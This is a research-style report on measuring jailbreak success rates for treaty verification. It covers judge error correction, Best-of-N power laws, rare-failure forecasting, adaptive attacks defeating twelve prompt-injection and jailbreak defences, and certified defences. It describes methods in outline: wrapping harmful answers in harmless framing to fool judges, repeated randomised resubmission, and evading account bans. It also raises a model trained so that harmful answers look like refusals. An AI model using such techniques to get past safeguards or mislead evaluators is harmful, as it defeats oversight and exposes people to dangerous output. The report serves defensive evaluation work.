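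| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The answers are the same in every row, but the success rate ranges from 3% to 53%. The three general models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a better model or rubric might miss far fewer successes. But a reader who saw only "an LLM judge found a 3% success rate" couldn't know that the judge had missed 94% of the successes.

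Gao then tried to mislead the judges by adding harmless framing around harmful answers while leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed 57% to 100% of each general model's correct verdicts but only 3.4% of the classifier's. But an attack that used the classifier's weights, which are public, reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two annotators examined 80 of the answers that had fooled a judge and, after settling five disagreements, agreed that all 80 were harmful. In two of the five, the framing had misled one of the annotators as well. A developer that wanted a low bypass rate could exploit this weakness by training its model to give answers that look like refusals.

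More careful judges are more accurate. Mu compared six on two human-labelled datasets, using the same grading model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions, scores the answer on each and combines the scores, was the most accurate. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the answers in the second dataset correctly, but more than a third of those it flagged as successful attacks had failed. The JADES team created the first dataset, which might have favoured their judge, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second, which came from the team behind a competing judge.

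A judge's accuracy in one study doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of answers in Gao's study, 88% on Mu's first dataset and 82% in a small test for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it agreed with people on 45% to 58% of answers to plain requests, depending on the model that gave them, on a sample where guessing would give 50%.

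The last study collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under several attacks. People labelled only the answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that judges get right. This makes the judges seem less accurate than they would on an ordinary mixture of answers. But many automated attacks run until a judge marks an answer as a success, so they also produce answers that one judge has already accepted, rightly or wrongly.

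Best-of-N is an attack that resubmits a request with random changes. On one small model, it had the highest success rate before *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. False alarms may also explain some of the strong results for repeated sampling elsewhere. A panel of judges would not necessarily help, since the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong.

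### What judge errors do to the rate

Two error rates are enough to calculate the effect. The true positive rate (TPR), which is another name for recall, is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If α is again the true success rate, the judge correctly flags a share TPR × α of all answers and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − α). The rate that a tester can expect to measure is the sum:

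expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Its errors fall differently, though:

- **System A:** with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.
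- **System B:** with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge catches more of the successful attacks on it and also raises more false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study where something similar happened. Two judges often misclassified one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

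If the error rates are known, a tester can work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, and therefore

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The paper also shows that an uncorrected success rate is too high when the true rate is low, because there are many failed attacks that the judge can mistake for successes, and too low when the true rate is high.

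Timm and colleagues checked the judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard against 600 human labels and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those rates applied everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average, just short of their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The error rates vary by area and by model, so the real effect could be larger or smaller, but a judge that misses this many successes will tend to make safeguards look stronger than they are.

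### When the true rate is close to zero

A treaty on dangerous capabilities would probably set a strict limit, and this is where false alarms do the most damage. Suppose that attacks on a system truly succeed 0.1% of the time, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. That is a lower false positive rate than Mu found for any of the six judges. The expected measurement is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.0109, or 1.09%.

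In a test with 10,000 answers, ten would be real successes. The judge would flag nine of them, along with about 100 harmless answers, so the measured rate would be about 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. A system that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured rate of 1.00%. If the limit were 0.5%, both systems would fail, and their measured rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

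If the error rates are exact, the correction recovers the true rate, because (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) is 0.1%. But a tester has to estimate them from a sample of human labels. If the estimated FPR were 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.2%, twice the true value. If it were 1.1%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

Lee and colleagues' formula for this uncertainty shows how much labelling the correction would need. With 600 human-labelled failures, roughly the scale of the studies above, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way, even with unlimited test answers. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 48,000 labelled failures, which would cost around $90,000 at the rate Souly and colleagues paid ($2,500 for 1,361 answers). A government could afford that, but specialists who can assess instructions for a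 chemical weapon would charge more, and there are few of them.

### What human review can repair

When few attacks succeed, having people read only the answers that the judge flags takes much less work. In the example above, they would read about 109 answers instead of 10,000 and find the nine real successes among them. This removes the false alarms without anyone needing to know the FPR. Gao recommends a rougher version, in which the tester multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision on a labelled sample.

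Neither method finds the successes that the judge missed. In the example, one harmful answer remains among some 9,890 that nobody has read, and a random check of a few hundred would almost certainly miss it. The tester can divide by the TPR to correct for these misses, but has to estimate the TPR from a separate collection of successful attacks. If a new attack produces answers unlike those in the collection, such as answers in code or another language, the judge may miss far more of them than the estimate suggests.

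The same problem arises when a tester measures a judge's error rates on one model and uses them to correct the results for another. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested cases where they also depend on the model. In simulations, the corrected comparison could be worse than the uncorrected one. In a real test with biology exam questions, the corrected comparison ranked the worse of two models higher, with apparent confidence. The distortion grows as the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks, because the correction divides by that gap.

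Those were exam questions, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that errors in judging jailbreaks also vary with the attack and the model. To estimate error rates for a treaty, testers would therefore need human labels for the system and attacks being tested, and new labels whenever either changed.

### When the experts disagree

All these repairs treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues do so explicitly, assuming that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Human labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labellers assess whether the model had tried to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if following it would fail in practice. Someone labelling for useful help could reasonably mark the same answer as a failed attack, and a judge can't match both labels.

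Clear instructions and training can reduce ordinary disagreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful, based on a manual review of 90 labelling assignments. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers from four models. Their agreement ranged from 0.53 for one model to 0.82 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They most often disagreed about whether an answer was a full refusal or a harmless reply, which wouldn't affect a count of harmful answers.

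Experts may also disagree because they hold different principles. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric, but their agreement scores were only 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each gave a coherent account of good practice. One prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the patient engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them held, and adding more psychiatrists wouldn't remove the disagreement.

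Weapons and cyberattacks may be easier to judge, since a chemist can say whether a synthesis route is correct and a programmer can run the code. But the chemist still has to decide whether a correct route counts if it is incomplete or already in a textbook. If two states answer these questions differently, each has its own α, and better measurement can't remove the difference. They would have to negotiate the standard, preferably with a set of graded example answers, before anyone could calculate a judge's error rates.

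## What happens to the rate when an attacker keeps trying?

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request at first and answer it on the hundredth try. Testers can usually make a few dozen to a few hundred tries per request, while an attacker with a script can make many thousands. If a treaty limit is meant to hold against persistent attackers, someone has to use the testers' results to predict how often attacks would succeed over thousands of tries.

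Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition alone in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models and collected 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests for which the model's most probable answer was harmful, then the share for which at least one of the 10,000 answers was harmful.

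| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge graded these answers, so some of the successes may be false alarms that built up over 10,000 tries. On Olmo, though, the judge flagged no answers for 82% of the requests.

Repeated tries help an attacker only if they differ. With the randomness switched off, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating the prompt doesn't help. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that variety can come only from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defences. It recommends that testers report, for each request, the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries. A value close to 1 means that nearly every try produced a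 different response.

### Best-of-N and the power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that success rises predictably with the number of tries. They ran their attack, which keeps resubmitting a request with random changes, on 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them when asked once in plain words, to 41% within 100 tries and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000. The team checked the flagged answers by hand and counted partial help as a success. The percentages are out of date because the models are from 2024, but later work has built on the relationship between tries and success.

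On three models, 500 randomly altered tries had at least 3.5 times the success rate of 500 identical ones. But when the team sent a successful altered prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) after *K* tries roughly follows

−log(ASR) = *c* × *K*^(−*d*),

where *c* and *d* are constants that depend on the model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is nearly the same as the share of requests still unbroken. At a success rate of 90%, for example, it is 0.105. In that range the formula is a power law for the unbroken share, meaning that every tenfold increase in tries divides the share by the same factor.

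Predictions of the success rate at 10,000 tries, made by applying the formula to the first 1,000, were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text prompts. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

### Why the average falls so slowly

A power law is surprising because the chance that *K* independent tries at a single request all fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) plotted the Best-of-N data separately for each request and found that this chance did fall exponentially for each one, and that only the average over requests followed a power law.

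This happens because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones break early and drop out, leaving harder and harder ones, so the average success rate per attempt falls even though the rate for each individual request does not.

A Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two settings, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose that the chance of success per try varies across requests according to Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and the density 99(1 − *p*)^98. Most requests then have a chance below 1%, and about 9% of them have a chance below 0.1%. To find the expected share still unbroken after *K* tries, average (1 − *p*)^*K* over this distribution:

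∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*K* × 99(1 − *p*)^98 d*p* = 99 ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^(*K* + 98) d*p* = 99/(99 + *K*).

The table compares this with a test set in which every request has a chance of exactly 1%.

| Tries | Unbroken if chances follow Beta(1, 99) | Unbroken if every chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 1% | practically 0% |

A tester who tried each request once would see no difference between the two sets. After 1,000 tries, the first set has about 2,000 times as many unbroken requests as the second. The unbroken requests in the first set have an average chance of only 1/1,100 (0.09%) of being broken per try, so the next thousand tries break far fewer requests than the first thousand did.

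For other Beta distributions, the unbroken share at large *K* is proportional to *K*^(−*a*), where a smaller *a* means more requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on each try. Ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests unbroken when *a* = 1, and about a third as many when *a* = 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *d* if and only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*d* − 1). After many attempts, the curve's shape therefore depends entirely on the hardest requests. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with a curve that fell faster than a power law. The model broke on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average's decline.

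### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Putting the average success rate into the formula for independent tries overstates a persistent attacker's success, because it treats hard requests like average ones. Using each request's own observed rate usually understates it, because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets a rate of zero, and the formula then gives it no chance of being broken, however many tries the attacker makes.

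*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. It then takes the share of requests unbroken after 100 tries and shrinks it as tries increase, using the fitted exponent *a*. Suppose 40% are unbroken after 100 tries and *a* is 0.5. The method predicts that 40% × (100/1,000)^0.5, or about 13%, will be unbroken after 1,000 tries, so the success rate rises from 60% to 87%.

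They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using the same 159 HarmBench requests. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the shortcut that uses each request's observed rate. The largest error was about six points, on GPT-4.1-mini, where the predicted rate was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. They also estimated how many tries an attack needs to reach 95%. In three cases the method's estimates were 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

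The older approach was to draw a straight line through the measured success rates on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often goes wrong. All the points come from the same answers, so they share errors, and some are much noisier than others. The slope may also differ between small and large budgets. Some of the extended lines reached success rates above 100%.

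Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and they sample the hardest requests more heavily, because a tester learns almost nothing about the far end of the curve from knowing whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. They checked their predictions against 10,000 recorded answers per request, so they could not measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000.

### Twelve million answers and a drifting exponent

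The Beta distribution is convenient, but real requests may not follow it. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tests a different model, taken from the physics of particles that stay in a trap until a random jolt carries them over a barrier. Here the trap is a refusal. Each request has its own barrier, and each altered version of the request adds another barrier of random height. Five numbers describe how these barriers vary across a test set.

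Biroli made 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests and collected 300 answers to every version from a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 3B, for a total of 12 million answers. Biroli then repeated the procedure with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. To check the predictions, Biroli also had each model answer 10,000 new versions of every request, once per version.

Most of the alterations added random noise to the values that represent the request inside the model. Only someone with the model's weights can make such changes. A smaller run with the text changes from the Best-of-N study showed the same general pattern, though the five numbers differed.

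The trap model used data from up to 100 versions per request to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta method was off by a factor of about 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. A plain power law did about as well as the Beta method on the larger model but was off by a factor of about 20 on the smaller one.

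The power law did badly because the exponent kept changing. On the larger model it rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000, so requests broke faster at large budgets than a line fitted at small ones would suggest. This is consistent with the Best-of-N study, whose forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. It is also a problem for writing a single exponent into an agreement, because the value would depend on how many tries the testers used.

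The size of the test set also limits the prediction. With 400 requests, the smallest nonzero unbroken share a tester can measure is 0.25%. When only one or two hard requests are left, the curve depends on those requests, and a tester can learn little about the system from it. Biroli argues that this explains why another team saw power laws change to exponential curves at large budgets.

### The same answers under different judges

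Biroli then had a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, grade the same 12 million answers. It marked 0.3% of them as harmful, while Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, had marked 4.4%. Only 0.12% were marked as harmful by both. The success rate per answer therefore depended on which judge was used and whether both had to agree.

The gap between the judges looks much smaller after 10,000 tries. In the separate run, the attack had succeeded on all 400 requests according to Granite, 395 (99%) according to HarmBench, and 361 (90%) if both judges had to agree. The judges still disagree about how much work the attack takes, but this is harder to see in the success rate as it approaches 100%.

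To check the two judges, Biroli labelled 500 answers from that run by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. An estimated 14% of the answers Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench had flagged. Granite did worst on the 20 hardest requests, where only 2 of the 97 labelled answers that it alone had flagged were harmful. Those requests determine the far end of the curve, which means that false alarms account for much of Granite's apparent 100%.

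The stricter judge isn't necessarily right either. Among 96 labelled answers that both judges had passed, three were harmful. If the same proportion held for all 3.8 million answers they passed, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught. With only three cases, the true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to nearly three times as much. The trap model predicted the rate at large budgets well under all three sets of labels, but it predicted the rate the judge would report, including the judge's errors.

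### Forecasting rare failures

Rare failures also matter to a developer when no user tries more than once. Angell and colleagues note that if a service receives a million requests a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per request will happen about once a day. Ordinary test sets are too small to catch such a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They want to know how dangerous the worst query in a large collection will be, using only a small sample. The method has four steps:

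1. Estimate each sampled query's chance *p* of producing the forbidden output.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many distributions, the theory predicts that the extreme scores will lie close to such a line.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the worst query in the large collection, such as 1 in 90,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

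They tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the forbidden output was one fixed sentence, because a program can calculate the probability of a given sentence without sampling any answers.

The forecasts were useful but rough. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. Some misses were far larger, which raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test, and the new method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

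Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku actually gave. The average error was 17 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5. An answer counted as useful if it contained a particular keyword, which is a weak test of whether it would help anyone.

In 2026, Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the chance that a model gives any answer a judge labels harmful, instead of the chance that it gives one fixed sentence. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a success. This technique, called importance sampling, gave about the same estimates as plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could measure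 chances of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. It requires the model's weights, so an outside inspector could use it on a closed model only with the developer's cooperation.

Because these estimates need less computation, the team could study the effect of wording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to deceive. Rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to confirm the lower figure, but the higher one is easy to check, and the team found that the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers within fewer tries than that. An attacker who tries 25 wordings may therefore get further than one who repeats a single wording 10,000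 times, and a test with one wording per request would miss this.

Angell and colleagues could use 30% of the reworded requests to predict fairly well how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be. Both parts came from the same 309 requests and the same rephrasing model, so this was a much easier problem than predicting what strangers will type.

### When the prediction fails

All these methods assume that the attacker will keep doing what the tester did. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn from earlier failures, such as PAIR. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. The old curve no longer applies once the attacker changes the attack, a new kind of attack appears or the model is updated, because every request then has a different probability of success.

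Developers can also cut an attack short by closing accounts. Suppose that a request has a 1% chance of success per try, and that each failed try carries a 5% risk of a ban. With unlimited tries and no bans, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. With bans, the chance of success before the account closes is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.05) = 17%.

Someone with ten accounts would still succeed 84% of the time if the developer never linked the accounts. The prediction therefore also depends on how quickly the developer detects abuse and how easily the attacker can open new accounts, and sampling the model measures neither. The unlimited curve applies when the attacker runs the model privately.

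The hardest cases are requests that never succeeded in the sample. If a request fails 100 times in a row, its chance of success per try could be zero or, at the usual 95% confidence level, as high as 3%. If it is 0.05%, an attacker has a 95% chance of failing 100 times in a row but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 100 failed tries is therefore not enough to tell this request from one that will never succeed.

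Statisticians can treat such a request as "censored", recording only that its chance of success is too low to have shown up. Leaving these requests out makes a system look weaker than it is. When Biroli dropped the 20 of 100 requests that had too few successes for an individual fit, Llama 3.1 8B's typical chance of a harmful answer roughly doubled. Keeping them in requires relying on the assumed shape of the distribution, because the data don't show how far below the limit their chances are. Under both the Beta distribution and the trap model, every request has some chance of success, so every request will eventually succeed. If a model lacks the information to answer a request, that prediction is wrong, and the curve will level off at a point that can't be determined from a small sample.

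For a treaty on weapons, these requests would probably matter most, since developers guard them most heavily. Testers could avoid the assumption by making more tries, but they would need about 300,000 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a single request's chance of success on each try is below 1 in 100,000.

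## Can testing show that no stronger attack exists?

All these forecasts are for an attacker who keeps using the testers' attack. A real attacker can switch to a different one, and a treaty limit would have to hold against that attack too.

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. A thousand failures show only that those attacks, and others like them, rarely work. To put this in symbols, fix the requests, the success criterion and the attempt budget, and let α(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. A treaty would be concerned with the worst case:

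*W* = the largest α(*a*) among all the attacks an attacker could use.

Every attack that testers measure gives a lower limit on *W*, because *W* is the largest value for any attack. Testing more attacks can only raise that limit. To set an upper limit, testers need some reason to believe that the attacks they didn't try are no better than the ones they did.

### What 3,000 failures prove

Statisticians do have a way to get an upper limit from a run of failures. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials succeeds with the same probability *p*. The chance of no successes at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

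(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications with a new operation and might conclude that there is no risk. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 patients.

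To show that a success rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success, because the upper limit on the rate after *n* such trials is about 3/*n*. A single success among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the tester would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 0.1%.

The rule assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a tester reaches 3,000 trials by sending ten slightly different versions of each of 300 requests. If the versions of a request nearly always succeed or fail together, the test contains only about 300 independent trials, and the limit is 1%. Testing more distinct requests could lower the limit.

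The rule also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. This is reasonable for a surgeon, whose next patients will probably resemble the last ones, but attackers choose their attacks. If 100 of a million possible attack prompts work, a tester who draws 3,000 at random has a 74% chance of finding none of the 100. The tester could then correctly report that fewer than 0.1% of the million prompts work. That limit applies to prompts picked at random, but serious attackers don't pick at random, and one who finds a working prompt can keep using it.

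Counting whole methods instead of prompts doesn't help much. If 12 attack methods all fail, up to 22% of similar methods could still work, according to the exact version of the rule. Even that limit assumes the 12 are a random sample of all methods, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of attack affects the results. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own reports. Those developers had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power. The team used adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence.

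Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for its user.

The automated attacks all repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the system's responses, and revised the most promising attempts. In one version, an attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and training updated its weights according to the scores. Another version kept a pool of candidate prompts and used a language model to rewrite them, with up to 800 queries to the target.

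The table draws on the paper and on Willison's (2025) transcription of its results chart, published in the blog series *Prompt injection*.

| Defence | Method | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 0% | 98% |
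| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a detector | 28% | 90% |
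| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |

Many of the figures for fixed attacks appear to come from Nasr and colleagues' own reruns, so they can differ from what the developers reported. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%. The chart shows 0% for Model Armor, but the detailed results show 28%. The 80% for Data Sentinel is how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and warn against ranking them by these numbers.

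The fixed and search attacks also gave different results on GPT-5 Mini without any added defence. The fixed attack never worked in 80 test cases, so the rule of three would put the upper limit on its success rate at about 4%. That limit applies only to the fixed attack. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases, and half of its successes took 58 queries or fewer.

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the detectors, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

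The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered many of the prompt-injection defences but neither of the two jailbreak defences, and the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program failed on nine. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them competed against a single run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, only one did better than the program. Still, even the adaptive rates are only lower limits, because a tester who used only the automated search would have wrongly recorded nine scenarios as secure.

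A defence can pass its developers' tests and still fail against a stronger attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published image-classifier defences whose developers had tried to test them with attacks tailored to each defence. In 2024, Scale, a company that sells AI data and testing, found that people attacking over several turns of conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time against language-model defences that automated attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. Developers can easily miss the attack that breaks their defence, because if they had thought of it, they would probably have built the defence differently.

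Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. They recommend that testers try as hard as possible to break the defence and give human attackers full details of how it works. This makes the measured success rate a much more informative lower limit on how often attacks can succeed, but a stronger attack could still exist.

### Guarantees against every attack of one kind

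A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Researchers call a defence certified if they can prove that no change to the input within a stated set will defeat it.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple defense called erase-and-check. A filter that labels text as harmful or safe checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to *d* tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

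Suppose *d* is 20 and an attacker adds 20 or fewer tokens to the end of a request that the filter would recognise. One of the 21 versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it whichever tokens the attacker chose. The system's detection rate on requests attacked this way is therefore at least as high as the filter's rate on plain requests. On a standard list of harmful requests, that rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose.

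Against attacks of this kind, the version with Llama 2 misses at most 8% of these requests, and establishing that upper limit doesn't require running any attacks. The system also wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts.

The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. These are rough numbers of versions to check for a prompt of 100 tokens, with *d* = 20:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
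|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,000 |
| In two blocks anywhere | 4 million |
| Scattered throughout | more than 10^20 |

Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that check only some of the possibilities, but those come without the guarantee.

### Guarantees by voting

Another route is randomised smoothing, in which the system makes several copies of the prompt, changes each one at random, and takes a majority vote over the results. It is meant to work because random changes should disrupt an attack more easily than the request it carries.

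SmoothLLM, an early defence of this type, changes random characters. Its guarantee, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, set it out, assumes that an added string stops working once at least *k* of its characters change. If a single copy disrupts the attack with probability *r*, the vote among *N* copies stops the attack with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) × *r*^*t* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

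where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time if *r* is 0.8, but only 15% of the time if *r* is 0.3. Voting thus makes a good filter better and a poor one worse.

The value of *r* depends heavily on *k*, the number of the attacker's characters that must change to break the attack. If the attacker added half of a 200-character prompt and the system changes 20 characters at random, *r* is above 99% when *k* is 5. When *k* is 15, *r* falls below 2% and the vote is almost useless.

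The proof therefore requires knowing *k*, the number of character changes that makes the attack fail, which varies by attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that such a threshold rarely exists, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change instead of dropping to zero. It proposes assuming only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability after *k* changes. Researchers can estimate that probability only for attacks they already have, so the guarantee still depends on which attacks they sampled, a problem the proof was supposed to remove.

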